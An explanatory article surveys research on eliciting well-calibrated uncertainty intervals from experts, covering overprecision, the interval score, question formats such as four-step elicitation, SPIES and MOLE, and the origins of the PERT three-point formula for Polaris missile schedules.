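# Eliciting Well-Calibrated Uncertainty Intervals from Experts

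## What an uncertainty interval is and when it is well calibrated

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting numerical judgments, with their uncertainty, from people who know a subject. Analysts use it when they need a number that no data set supplies, such as the risk that debris will strike a crewed spacecraft or the cost of a project nobody has tried before. The expert usually answers with a range. For instance, an engineer who has inspected a damaged turbine might give an 80% interval of 2 to 12 weeks for the repair, which means the engineer puts an 80% probability on the repair time falling in that range. By the usual convention, the other 20% is split evenly between a 10% chance that the repair takes less than 2 weeks and a 10% chance that it takes more than 12.

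The ends of such an interval are quantiles. A quantile is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies, so 2 weeks is the engineer's 10% quantile and 12 weeks is the 90% quantile (older papers write "fractile"). An interval that leaves equal probability on each side, as this one does, is called a central interval. Its stated level is the probability it is meant to contain, here 80%. Interviewers often ask for the ends one at a time. In a typical example from *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence* (Clemen and Lichtendahl, 2002), the expert is asked for a figure that Delta Airlines' operating profit next year has only a 5% chance of exceeding. That figure is the expert's 95% quantile.

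A repair that took 15 weeks would not prove the engineer wrong, because the engineer allowed a 20% chance of a result outside the range. To test the claim, an analyst needs many intervals from the same person and the true values. The hit rate is the share of intervals that contain the true value, and a person is calibrated if the hit rate matches the stated level over many questions. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) make the same point about single statements in *Calibration of Probabilities*: one false statement does not discredit a judge who gave it a probability of 0.7, but something is wrong with a judge who gives 0.7 to 10,000 unrelated statements of which only 25 are true.

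Overprecision is the habit of giving intervals that are too narrow for their stated confidence level. Moore and Healy's *The Trouble With Overconfidence* distinguishes it from overrating one's own performance and overrating one's rank among other people, which are also called overconfidence. An expert who does neither can still give intervals that are far too narrow.

Some uncertainty comes from chance. A person who knows that a die is fair still cannot predict the next roll, and studying the die longer will not help. Other uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. For example, the Nile has a definite length, but a person asked to estimate it may not know what it is.

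### Why calibration is not enough

An expert's hit rate can match the stated confidence level exactly even if the expert knows nothing. If asked for 80% intervals for a hundred repair times, the engineer could answer "between zero and a million weeks" eighty times and "between zero and one second" the other twenty. The hit rate would be 80%, but none of the answers would help anyone plan a repair. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, therefore say that forecasters should make their distributions as concentrated as possible while remaining calibrated.

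In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) illustrate the appeal of narrow ranges with two estimates of a house's selling price: $480,000 to $520,000, and $200,000 to $800,000. If the house sells for $500,000, both ranges contain the price, but only the first helps someone decide what to bid. They suspect that many people would still prefer the first estimate if the house sold for $525,000, just outside that range.

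An essay on the forum LessWrong, *the case for overconfidence is overstated*, defends narrow intervals on the grounds that people sensibly trade accuracy for information in ordinary talk. For example, a dinner guest says "5:30ish" rather than "between 5 and 8", which would nearly always be right but would annoy the host. A reader objected that nobody asks for 90% intervals at dinner, whereas a researcher who asks for one has specified the confidence level they want. The objection seems right for elicitation, because whoever uses the interval will assume the stated level is accurate. Conversational habit also does not fully explain narrow intervals. If people gave their everyday 50% ranges whatever level was requested, their 50% intervals would be calibrated, but in the early experiments they were not.

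### The interval score

A single number can take account of both width and misses. For a central interval from l to u with stated level 1 − α, and a true value x, the interval score is

$$S_\alpha(l,u;x) = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-x,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(x-u,\,0)$$

A lower score is better. The first term is the width of the range, and the other two add a penalty proportional to how far the truth falls below or above it. Gneiting and Raftery, who trace the rule to Dunsmore (1968) and Winkler (1972), write it with a minus sign so that higher is better. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) recommended the form used here for forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths.

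For the engineer's 80% interval, α is 0.2 and 2/α is 10. If the repair takes 15 weeks, the width contributes 10 and the miss of 3 weeks contributes 10 × 3, for a score of 40. A repair of 9 weeks would have scored 10. The multiplier rises with the stated level, to 20 at 90% and 100 at 98%. If the two house price estimates are treated as 90% intervals, the rule matches the intuition that McKenzie and colleagues describe. At a sale price of $525,000, the narrow estimate scores 40,000 + 20 × 5,000 = 140,000, and the wide one scores 600,000. The wide estimate scores better only if the price is above $548,000 or below $452,000.

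An expert gets the lowest average score by reporting honest quantiles, so statisticians call the scoring rule proper. Suppose the engineer's upper end is 12 weeks, but they privately think there is a 15% chance that the repair will take longer. Raising the upper end by 0.1 weeks adds 0.1 to the width and cuts the penalty by 10 × 0.1 = 1 if the repair runs over. This reduces the average penalty by about 0.15, more than the added width, so the engineer should raise the end. If the chance of an overrun is only 5%, the reduction is about 0.05, and the engineer should lower the end instead. The two effects balance when the chance of an overrun is 10%, which puts the upper end at the 90% quantile. In general, they balance when 2/α times the probability beyond the upper end equals 1, so that probability is α/2. The same reasoning applies to the lower end.

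The argument depends on the interval being central. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) reports that no scoring rule can elicit a person's shortest 80% interval in the same way. An interviewer who asks for "a range you are 80% sure of" has not specified which of many 80% ranges the expert should give.

Gneiting and Raftery also ran a simulation in which good and bad intervals had nearly the same hit rate. They generated a long series of numbers in which the spread of each value depends on the one before, and forecast it 100,000 times at the 95% level by three methods. All three had hit rates within 0.1 percentage points of 95%. The first method used the true quantiles at each step, and its intervals had an average width of 4.00 and an average score of 9.55, where lower is better. The second repeated one fixed interval, with a width of 5.45 and a score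 of 16.09. The third was designed to minimize average width. It reduced the width to 3.79 but scored 10.64, because its interval shrank to a single point when the next value was hardest to predict.

The score is in the same units as the quantity, so an average over questions about weeks and questions about dollars means little, and two experts' averages are comparable only if both answered the same questions. When forecasters give several intervals for one quantity, Bracher and colleagues combine the scores into a weighted average, which remains proper.

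### How many questions a check needs

Hit rates are noisy. A calibrated expert who gives twenty 90% intervals should expect 18 hits, but will get 15 or fewer about 4% of the time if the questions are independent. An analyst might therefore treat 15 or fewer hits as evidence of overprecision. This test usually detects severe overprecision but often misses mild overprecision. An expert whose true hit rate is 50% would pass, with 16 or more hits, less than 1% of the time, while one whose true hit rate is 80% would pass about 63% of the time.

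A test with a hundred questions works much better. A calibrated expert then gets 84 hits or fewer about 4% of the time, while the person with a true hit rate of 80% does so about 87% of the time. But few working experts will answer a hundred questions whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon learn. Most checks on real experts therefore use a few dozen at most, and the chi-square calibration score that some analysts use to weight experts has the same limit.

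Clemen and Lichtendahl examined the record of an expert in a study of space debris, who gave 90% intervals for the number of tracked objects put into orbit in each of 26 years. Eighteen of the true values fell outside the intervals, where a calibrated expert would expect two or three. The questions were hardly independent, since one wrong idea about launches could throw off the intervals for many years, but no plausible allowance for that would make the expert well calibrated.

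Pooling answers from many people does not remove the difficulty if they all answer the same few questions. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that a short list may happen to contain mostly deceptive questions, which nearly everyone gets wrong in the same direction.

### What the early studies found

Their review gathered the experiments done up to 1976 and reported a nearly universal bias toward distributions that were too narrow. Between 20% and 50% of true values fell outside intervals that should have missed only 2%. The table lists some of the studies they covered.

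| Who answered, and about what | Stated level | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Business students, general quantities, before training (Alpert and Raiffa) | 98% | 61% |
| The same students after feedback | 98% | 77% |
| 37 graduate students, 55 quantities (Hession and McCarthy) | 98% | 53% |
| 31 people supplied with historical data (Brown) | 98% | 58% |
| Weather forecasters, tomorrow's high temperature, two experiments (Murphy and Winkler) | 75% | 73% and 79% |
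| Weather forecasters, temperature and rain up to five days ahead (Staël von Holstein) | 98% | 70% |

Brown's result is the most discouraging because the participants had the past record of each quantity in front of them, and on 11 of the 14 questions they would have had no misses if they had simply copied the historical minimum and maximum. Weather forecasters did very well in one setting and poorly in another. Lichtenstein and colleagues could not say whether the good results came from training, daily practice or the kind of quantity involved. How far ahead people forecast may also matter. In a production-scheduling game that Lichtenstein and colleagues also review, players' 98% intervals missed 32% of the time three simulated days ahead and 7% one day ahead.

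In 1969, Alpert and Raiffa also varied the stated level, which made little difference to how often the intervals missed the truth. One group gave 98% intervals and missed 46% of the time. A second gave 99.8% intervals and missed 40%. A third gave what they considered the minimum and maximum possible values and missed 47%. Language models show a similar pattern. In *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025), Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues put order-of-magnitude estimation questions to several small models. One of them, GPT-4o-mini, gave intervals that contained the truth 63%, 59% and 64% of the time at stated levels of 90%, 95% and 99%. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), eleven models estimated population statistics, and their 95% intervals contained the truth between 9% and 44% of the time.

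Most of the early experiments asked for 98% or 50% intervals. For 90% intervals, Clemen and Lichtendahl, citing the 1982 edition of the review, report that many assessors capture the true value 40–60% of the time, while McKenzie and colleagues give 30–60% as typical. Alpert and Raiffa's 50% intervals contained about a third of the true values. According to a 2025 post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges*, such intervals would need to be about 1.5 times as wide to contain half of them, assuming a normal distribution. By the same calculation, 90% intervals that contain the true value half the time would need to be about 2.4 times as wide to be well calibrated.

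Many of these results come from students who knew little about the questions, so McKenzie and colleagues tested whether experts do better. They gave 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals the same 40 questions, half about the university and half about the industry, so that each group was expert on one half. On questions that asked for a percentage, the 90% intervals contained the true value 44% of the time for experts and 41% for novices. On questions that asked for a quantity, the figures were 43% and 36%. The experts did know more, since the midpoints of their intervals were closer to the truth, but on the percentage questions their intervals were also narrower, which offset nearly all of that advantage. Another 136 students, who guessed the results on the percentage questions, expected the experts' intervals to contain the true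 value about 75% of the time.

A low hit rate can therefore come from ranges that are too narrow, centred in the wrong place, or both. The space-debris expert's ranges had both faults, and Clemen and Lichtendahl estimate that the expert's central guesses were about two and a half times too high. *Wide of the Mark*, an experimental paper on the causes of overprecision, gives another reason to take misplaced centres seriously. In its experiments, people gave distributions that were too wide when they judged chance events with known probabilities. This is hard to explain if people generally prefer narrow ranges. It fits better with people failing to notice that their beliefs about a quantity are wrong, though an experiment on chance events cannot establish that for questions of fact.

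## How the wording of the question changes the interval

Some ways of asking for an interval often lead people to give a wider one. Researchers have compared ways of asking since the 1970s, mostly to try to raise hit rates to the stated level. The table shows six formats. The wording for the single range, the two bounds and the bins is from Haran's doctoral dissertation, *Subjective Probability Interval Estimates*. The four-step wording is from *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020), and the last format is from *More-or-less elicitation (MOLE)* (Welsh and Begg, 2018).

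| Format | Question to the expert | How the analyst gets the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Single range | Enter two numbers, "one low and one high", so that you are 90% sure the value lies between them | Takes it as given |
| Two bounds | Name a number "sufficiently high that you are 95% sure" the value will be below it; then, separately, a number low enough that you are 95% sure the value will be above it | Joins the two answers |
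| Three points | Give a lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess, with an 80% chance that the value lies between the limits | Takes the limits as given |
| Four steps | "Realistically, what do you think the LOWEST plausible value could be?" Then the same for the highest, a best guess, and your confidence that the range holds the true value | Stretches or shrinks the range to the level needed |
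| Preset bins (SPIES) | How likely is the value to fall in each of these ranges? The answers must add up to 100% | Adds up bins, starting from the likeliest |
| More-or-less choices (MOLE) | Which of these two numbers is closer to the true value, and how sure are you, from 50% to 100%? Repeat ten times | Removes the values that the expert's certain answers rule out |

### Splitting the question

Soll and Klayman (2004) compared asking for a single 80% range with asking separately for two bounds, each of which the person was 90% sure of. The single ranges contained the truth only about 40% of the time, an overprecision of roughly 40 percentage points. Overprecision shrank when they asked for two separate bounds, and fell to under 20 points when they also asked for a middle estimate. They suggest that each extra question prompts people to search their memory again and find evidence that they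 missed the first time. Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), whose work Mandel and colleagues review, got a similar result with separate groups. One group gave both ends of a range, a second gave only lower ends and a third gave only upper ends. The ends from the second and third groups were further apart than those from the first.

Haran found no such gain in hit rate. In the experiment, 103 Pittsburgh residents forecast the city's high temperature a month ahead using separate bounds, a single range question and preset bins. The separate bounds gave ranges averaging 33°F wide, compared with 24°F for the single question, but both formats captured the true temperature 73.8% of the time. A few extreme answers account for part of the extra width. The result is weaker evidence than the sample size might suggest, because the true temperatures were all between 67°F and 73°F, so the participants were in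 effect answering one question.

The interviewer can also change the stated level. Budescu and Du (2007) found that 90% intervals were too narrow, 70% intervals were about right and 50% intervals were too wide. That would make it sensible to ask for a 70% interval and widen it afterwards. However, Brown (2019), in *Eliciting Expert Opinion in Acquisition Cost and Schedule Estimating*, found overprecision at every level among business and engineering experts. Pooling 17 surveys with about 21,000 predictions, Brown reports these average hit rates:

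| Stated level | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 21% | 33% | 45% | 31% | 36% |

Different people answered different questions at each level, so the table cannot show the effect of changing the level alone. For example, all the 80% intervals are chief financial officers' forecasts of stock market returns. But the table does show that a lower stated level does not guarantee calibration.

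### The four-step procedure

Four-step elicitation lets experts set their own confidence level. They give a realistic low value, a realistic high value and a best guess, and then say how likely the range is to contain the truth. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) tested it in three studies in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*. In the first two, they asked 21 and 24 epidemiologists and public health experts about rates of infectious disease, and in the third, 34 ecologists and biologists about populations of marine invertebrates. Across the three studies, 80% intervals contained the truth 68.1% of the time, an overprecision of 11.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3).

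This is much better than the hit rates in most earlier work, but those came from different people answering different questions. The second and third studies, which had 58 experts between them, compared the four-step procedure directly with a three-point one. The four-step intervals were less overprecise by 0.61 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true advantage could be large or close to zero. The procedure is nevertheless used in the IDEA protocol, which adds group discussion and averaging, and in some models of AI risk.

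In one question format, experts give the limits of the interval before their best guess. The designers chose this order because an expert who starts with a best guess may anchor on it, adjusting too little from that number when setting the limits. Mandel and colleagues tested the order in three online experiments with 550 people from Canada and the United States. Each person answered 18 questions about percentages. Some were general knowledge, such as the share of an adult's bones that are in the head. Others were about the other respondents, such as the share who had petted a cat in the last three days, so nobody could look up the answers. About half the participants gave their best guess first, and the rest gave it last.

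The order of the questions made no significant difference to the width of the ranges, people's confidence in them or the hit rates. After rescaling to 80%, the intervals contained the truth 65%, 67% and 62% of the time in the three experiments, close to what Speirs-Bridge and colleagues found with experts. Best guesses were slightly more accurate when they came last, with an average error of about 20 percentage points instead of 21 or 22, but the difference was significant in only one of nine tests. Brown recommends asking for the limits first to reduce overprecision and cites Soll and Klayman in support, but they found that hit rates did not depend on where the best guess came. An interviewer who needs all the numbers anyway can start with the limits without harm, but is unlikely to get wider ranges by doing so.

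In the first two experiments, about a quarter of the sets of answers were incomplete or contradictory (for instance, the best guess fell outside the limits). In the third, the task moved to the start of the survey, with a reminder that the low value must be below the other two, and the share of usable sets rose from 75% to 89%.

### Rescaling a four-step answer

Experts who choose their own confidence level will choose different ones, so the analyst has to convert their ranges to a common level. Let L, B and U be the low value, best guess and high value, C the expert's confidence and S the level the analyst wants. The usual linear rule is

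$$L' = B-(B-L)\frac{S}{C}, \qquad U' = B+(U-B)\frac{S}{C}$$

Suppose an expert gives a low of 20, a best guess of 30 and a high of 50, with 60% confidence. Converting this to an 80% interval multiplies each distance from the best guess by S/C, which is 80/60, or 1.33. The lower distance grows from 10 to 13.3 and the upper from 20 to 26.7, so the interval runs from about 16.7 to 56.7.

The linear rule is exact only if the probability on each side of the best guess is spread evenly. The expert's distribution would then end at 13.3 and 63.3, with no chance of a value outside those limits. Few experts who are only 60% sure of the range they gave would accept that. If each side instead follows half of a normal curve and holds half the probability, the multiplier is 1.28/0.84, or 1.52, because the central 80% of a normal distribution extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the middle and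 the central 60% extends 0.84. The interval becomes about 14.8 to 60.5.

At 80% the two rules nearly agree, but they separate quickly at higher levels:

| Level wanted | Linear rule | Normal curve on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16.7 to 56.7 | 14.8 to 60.5 |
| 90% | 15.0 to 60.0 | 10.5 to 69.1 |
| 95% | 14.2 to 61.7 | 6.7 to 76.6 |

When the analyst shrinks a range, the linear rule gives a wider interval than the normal curve. If an expert is 95% sure the value lies between 20 and 50, the 80% interval is 21.6 to 46.8 by the linear rule and 23.5 to 43.1 by the normal curve.

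Both rules can produce impossible values. For an expert who gives 2, 10 and 40 weeks with 50% confidence, the linear rule produces an 80% interval starting at −2.8 weeks. For quantities that must be positive, *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* recommends widening on a logarithmic scale, which means multiplying and dividing instead of adding and subtracting. In its example, an intuitive range of 20,000 to 100,000 for the American football player Tom Brady's career passing yards becomes about 13,000 to 150,000 when made one and a half times as wide on the log scale. The answer is 89,214, which the original range also contained. For the expert who gave 20, 30 and 50, the normal-curve multiplier on a log scale gives an 80% interval of about 16.2 to 65.3.

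A single confidence figure also does not specify how the remaining probability divides between the two sides. An expert who is 60% sure that a value lies between 20 and 50 may put 10% below 20 and 30% above 50. Brown suggests asking for those two probabilities separately, then showing the expert the widened limits and asking whether any conceivable scenario could lead to a value outside them.

Some organisations have found a workable multiplier by trial and error. A reader who replied to the blog post runs a rating system that needs tournament directors to estimate new players' strength. The directors imagined the best and worst players they expected to enter, then divided the range between them by six to get a standard deviation. This did not work, but dividing by four has worked well. On a normal curve, a range of six standard deviations contains 99.7% of cases and a range of four contains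 about 95%, so the extremes the directors imagined were less extreme than the organisers had assumed.

### Is the gain better judgment or arithmetic?

Suppose two experts both give a lower limit of 20, a best guess of 30 and an upper limit of 50. The first answers the three-point question, which sets the confidence level at 80%, so the analyst records an 80% interval of 20 to 50. The second answers the four-step question and reports 60% confidence, so the analyst widens the interval to 16.7 to 56.7 to bring it to 80%. The second interval will contain the truth more often, although both experts know the same things and gave the same limits.

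The 60% is still a useful judgment. A person who cannot produce an 80% range when asked may be able to recognise that the range they have just given deserves only 60% confidence. But recognising this is different from thinking harder about the quantity, which is the benefit people usually claim for extra questions.

In the experiments by Mandel and colleagues, average confidence was between 73% and 76%. Rescaling a typical interval from 74% to 80% widens it by only 8%, so the hit rates of 62–67% must come mostly from the limits people named rather than from rescaling. However, the experiments had no group that gave ranges at a fixed confidence level, so it is unclear whether the four-step wording made those limits wider.

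Welsh and Begg obtained much worse results with nearly the same four questions. In one experiment, 20 people answered 15 factual questions by giving a minimum, a maximum, a most likely value and their confidence in the range. Their average confidence was 67%, but the ranges contained the truth only 37% of the time. Stretching the ranges by a fifth, to bring the stated confidence up to 80%, would be very unlikely to close that gap. The questions were hard, with a typical error of about half the true value, and people may interpret "minimum" differently from "realistic low". Still, the four-step format clearly does not produce a hit rate of about two thirds on every subject.

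### Probabilities for preset bins

The SPIES format (subjective probability interval estimates) divides the range of possible values into bins. For the Pittsburgh temperature forecast, Haran used nine: below 40°F, seven bins of ten degrees, and 110°F or above. To get a 90% interval, a program starts with the most likely bin and adds neighbouring bins until one more would take the total probability past 90%. It then adds only the fraction of the next bin required to reach 90%.

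Intervals built this way did better than direct ones in all three of Haran's comparisons:

| Task | Participants | Direct 90% range | 90% range from bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh temperature a month ahead | 103 | 73.8% | 88.3% |
| Washington temperature a month ahead | 116 | 29.2% | 73.9% |
| Years in which US presidents were first elected | 334 | 54.3% | 76.9% |

The Washington comparison overstates the advantage of the bins. Half of the people who used bins saw a scale from −15°F to 84°F, and the others saw one from −65°F to 134°F. Both scales have their middle at 34.5°F and the true temperatures were between 31°F and 40°F, so anyone who favoured the middle would have done well. The question about presidents is a better test, because the true years were scattered over the twentieth century and everyone knew the limits were 1900 and 1999. The bins produced intervals 36 years wide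 on average for that question, compared with 18 when people were asked directly. The middles of the intervals from the bins were not significantly closer to the truth than those from the direct question in any of the three experiments, so the higher hit rates came mainly from greater width.

Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, argue that the extra width may be an artefact of showing people a row of bins. People may feel obliged to put something in most of the bins, even those they consider impossible. For example, someone might believe the temperature will be in the 60s or 70s, with equal chances. If they put 50% in each of those bins, their 90% interval is 18 degrees wide. If they instead put 40% in each and 5% in each of the bins for the 40s, 50s, 80s and 90s, the interval grows to 40 degrees, even though their belief about the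 weather is the same.

Hu and Simmons avoided this problem by measuring everyone's confidence in the same way. Participants first made a prediction, such as how many points a football team would score that weekend. Some then filled in bins, while others gave a 90% interval or did neither. Everyone then rated their confidence and estimated the chance that their prediction was close to the result. In one study they could also keep a 20-cent bonus or stake it on their prediction for a chance at 40 cents. Across ten preregistered studies, filling in bins usually raised confidence and sometimes made no difference. Hu and Simmons had expected it to lower confidence, as it had in earlier work. They suggest that assigning probabilities reinforces what people already believe.

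These studies measured confidence in a best guess and did not check whether intervals built from bins contain the truth, so an analyst who only wants a higher hit rate could go on using bins. But the interval's width depends partly on the analyst's choice of bins. In the Washington experiment, people who had ten bins gave some probability to 4.2 of them on average. People who had twenty used 6.4, too few to make up for the smaller bins, so their intervals were narrower. With bins of ten degrees, the average width was about 33 degrees whether the scale covered 100 degrees or 200.

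Haran also reported that practice with bins affected answers to ordinary questions. People who had first used bins for eight presidents gave direct 90% ranges 20.8 years wide for the other eight, while people who started with direct ranges gave ranges 15.6 years wide. This effect would be better evidence of a real change in thinking, because the later ranges involve no bins, but Hu and Simmons could not reproduce it in what they consider a cleaner test.

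### Repeated more-or-less choices

MOLE (more-or-less elicitation) builds an interval from a series of comparisons instead of asking the expert to name limits. The range starts very wide. In each of ten rounds, a computer draws two numbers from it at random, and the expert says which is closer to the truth and how sure they are. If the expert picks 100 over 200 and is 100% sure, the computer removes everything above 150, since those values are closer to 200. The range left after the last round is the interval. The computer also converts the less certain answers into guesses and averages them to get a best guess. For example, choosing 200 over 100 with 70% confidence counts as a guess of 170. Welsh and Begg designed the procedure so that a value stays in the range until the expert rules it out, on the theory that people leave out many values they would not actually rule out when naming limits.

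In the first experiment, 31 students estimated the number of circles on a screen. MOLE's ranges contained the true number about 85% of the time, compared with less than 30% for three formats that asked directly for a minimum and a maximum. But MOLE's ranges were 264 circles wide on average, out of a starting range of 400, while the direct ranges were 72 to 84 wide. The true numbers were always between 100 and 300, so a person who answered "68 to 332" every time would have matched MOLE's average width and never missed. MOLE's best guesses are more persuasive evidence in its favour. For the typical participant, they had a correlation of 0.79 with the true numbers, compared with roughly zero for the direct formats.

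Part of MOLE's benefit seems to come from asking repeatedly. In a second experiment with circles, people gave direct ranges for the same picture ten times, mixed in with 30 other pictures so that they would not notice the repetition. Welsh and Begg then combined the ten ranges into one that ran from the lowest minimum to the highest maximum. The combined ranges had a hit rate of 89%, against 91% for MOLE, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, MOLE took 3 minutes, while the direct ranges took 17 with the other pictures mixed in.

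The choice of starting range is a more serious problem. For ten of the 15 factual questions in the third experiment, the range ran from zero to either two or five times the true answer, so the numbers the computer chose gave the MOLE group information that the other groups did not have. The other five questions had percentages as answers, so all the groups had the same natural limits. On those, the hit rate for MOLE ranges was about 20 points below people's confidence in them, compared with 18 and 25 points for the two direct formats. MOLE ranges still had the higher hit rate, but people were also more confident in them, so the advantage in calibration disappeared.

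The most realistic test involved 158 oil company staff in the United States and Britain, who forecast prices, share values and weather 7 and 28 days ahead. MOLE ranges contained the outcome about 93% of the time and direct ranges about 75%. Welsh and Begg had to set the starting ranges without knowing the outcomes, and they set those for the price of silver too narrow. The price moved so far that some American participants could not have captured it whatever they chose, so they dropped the question from the American results. Anyone using MOLE on a quantity with no track record would face the same risk and could not tell which questions to drop.

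### Why people give narrow ranges

Anchoring on a best guess is the oldest of the proposed explanations, but experiments on the order of questions give it little support. Besides the null results from Soll and Klayman and from Mandel and colleagues, Welsh and Begg found no difference in hit rates between people who stated a best guess before their range and people who stated none. Block and Harper (1991) even found that writing down a best guess first improved calibration. However, experts may silently form a best guess whatever the order of the questions, and these experiments cannot rule out anchoring on that guess.

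Another explanation, proposed by Juslin, Winman and Hansson (2007), is that people recall only a few similar cases and treat their spread as the spread of all cases. For example, an engineer might remember how long four similar repairs took and be nearly certain that the next will fall between the shortest and the longest. But a new repair of the same kind is equally likely to rank anywhere among the five, so it has a 40% chance of being the shortest or the longest and falling outside the range. The hit rate would be 60%, and reaching 80% would take nine remembered repairs.

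The same engineer could do better with a range that somebody else has chosen, such as 2 to 12 weeks. The share of remembered repairs that fall within that range is, on average, the right probability for it, even with a small sample. This fits with Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), who found that people are still somewhat overprecise when they judge ranges, but less so than when they produce them. Judging one's own range may help less because nearly all the remembered cases that produced the range will lie inside it. Ferretti and colleagues (2016) found only a limited benefit when the same people produced the ranges and then judged them.

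Welsh and Begg tested two ways of prompting people to look for overlooked evidence. Neither raised hit rates noticeably, which suggests that overlooked evidence is not the whole problem. In one experiment, they showed participants values well outside their range, supposedly from earlier participants, and invited them to revise it. In another, participants imagined that the truth lay outside their range, decided on which side, and then revised the range.

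Yaniv and Foster (1995) attribute narrow ranges to a deliberate preference for informative answers. The confidence ratings that Welsh and Begg collected give a rough idea of how much this preference could explain. A range from minimum to maximum should always contain the truth, but on the factual questions people gave their own ranges only a 67% chance of containing it, and the true figure was 37%. They were therefore aware of about half of the shortfall, as one would expect if they knowingly left out values they considered possible. A preference for informative answers does not explain the other half, because they were unaware of it. On the circles, people gave their direct ranges a chance of about 75% when the true figure was about 25%, so they were aware of only a third of the shortfall.

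People also show overprecision in tasks that don't involve intervals. Mannes and Moore found that the surer people were of an estimate, the less they adjusted it in response to feedback or the consequences of being wrong, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors*. This makes it harder to attribute the whole effect to confusion about phrases like "90% sure".

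Some of the effect may still be a product of measurement. *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* notes that some researchers doubt whether overconfidence exists, because most studies measure it by lumping together answers to many different questions. In one of Hu and Simmons's football studies, the width of a person's 90% interval barely correlated with whether that person would bet on their own prediction (−0.05), while direct measures of confidence correlated with betting at 0.28. A narrow interval may reflect how a person answers such questions more than how sure they are, so an analyst should hesitate to conclude that the expert with the narrowest range is the most certain.

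### Warnings and feedback

Telling people about overprecision does little to reduce it. Welsh and Begg cite their own earlier work with the oil industry, in which awareness of the bias did not eliminate it, and older experiments in which urging people to widen their ranges also failed. The psychologist Jonathan Baron, replying to *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges*, predicted that no mathematical correction would work consistently either, but thought some psychological methods might help a lot. Baron gave preset bins as one example, but Hu and Simmons's results count against it.

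Feedback on people's own answers has worked better. Brown describes a study by Goldenson and Stoddard (2013) in which graduate students with industry experience estimated the size and effort of completed software projects. They were supposed to give ranges that were certain to contain the answer, but only 10% of the ranges did in the first round. After the researchers told them how overconfident they had been, the figure rose to 50% in the second round and 70% in the third, still short of the intended 100%. Alpert and Raiffa's students had also improved with feedback. Unlike a general warning, the feedback in both studies showed people how they had done on the same kind of question they were about to answer. Hit rates alone do not show whether the software estimators had learned to tell uncertain projects from predictable ones or had simply made every range wider.

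## The PERT formula and the argument that it cannot express ignorance

An expert who gives a lowest value, a most likely value and a highest value has not said how likely the values in between are. Analysts often fill that gap with a formula called PERT. For a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b, it is

$$\text{mean}=\frac{a+4m+b}{6},\qquad \text{standard deviation}=\frac{b-a}{6}$$

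The PERT formula dates from 1958 and is still in use. *Approaches for estimating activity durations and probabilities* (Smith, 2026) lists it among three techniques that project planners have used widely. *Evaluation of mean and variance approximations in three point estimation* (Ortiz and Schwarz) reports that 17 of the 52 people surveyed at a 2014 meeting of project managers in Uruguay used three-point estimates. It also cites a Brazilian survey in which 21 of 55 IT managers used them at least sometimes. Critics object that PERT gives experts no way to say how little they know.

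### A formula for missile schedules

In January 1958, the US Navy's Special Projects Office began looking for a better way to track the development of the Polaris submarine missile, with help from the consultants Booz, Allen & Hamilton and the manufacturer Lockheed. They called the project the Program Evaluation Research Task (PERT), and later renamed it the Program Evaluation and Review Technique. The programme might have 5,000 or more events to follow. Much of the work was new, so there were few records of how long similar work had taken. The Office's *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958) set out the method in July, and *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation* (Malcolm, Roseboom and colleagues, 1959) described it in a journal the next year.

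The team drew the programme as a network of activities, each of which could start only when certain others had finished. They then asked the engineers responsible for each activity for three times:

- The likely time was the single most probable one.
- The optimistic time was one the engineer had "practically no hope" of beating, though good luck might bring the work close to it.
- The pessimistic time was one that the work might exceed in one out of a hundred similar activities.

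The pessimistic time gave the team the most trouble, because nobody can guarantee a date for a research result. The team told engineers to leave out "acts of God", a broad category that included wrecks and unusual strikes. If every expert expected a research project to succeed and it failed, that counted as an act of God too, so engineers had to allow for failure only if the experts disagreed. A PERT range therefore left out surprises, which are what an overconfident group most needs to allow for. The team considered asking for a time that assumed success, together with a probability of success, but did not adopt the idea at this stage.

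### How the team derived it

The team needed a mean and a standard deviation for each activity so that they could add up activities along a path through the network. They first set the standard deviation to a sixth of the range, (b − a)/6, because they reasoned that this is roughly right for a distribution with one peak.

For the mean, they did not want to use the likely time itself. In the estimates they had already collected, the likely time was often closer to the optimistic end than to the pessimistic one, and they expected work to overrun it more often than not. They therefore needed a curve that could lean to one side, and chose the beta distribution, a family of curves that start and stop at fixed limits. Its density at time t is proportional to

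$$(t-a)^{p}\,(b-t)^{q}$$

The numbers p and q control the shape. Two conditions determine them: the peak must be at the likely time, and the standard deviation must be a sixth of the range. If r is the position of the likely time within the range, so that r = (m − a)/(b − a), these conditions lead to a cubic equation:

$$p^3+(36r^3-36r^2+7r)\,p^2-20r^2p-24r^3=0$$

Solving it for each activity would have been a nuisance in 1958, so the team solved it for five values of r, calculated the mean for each, and noticed that the results lay close to the straight line (4r + 1)/6.

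| Position of the likely time (r) | Exact mean, as a share of the range | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.205 | 0.167 |
| 1/8 | 0.254 | 0.250 |
| 1/4 | 0.323 | 0.333 |
| 3/8 | 0.408 | 0.417 |
| 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

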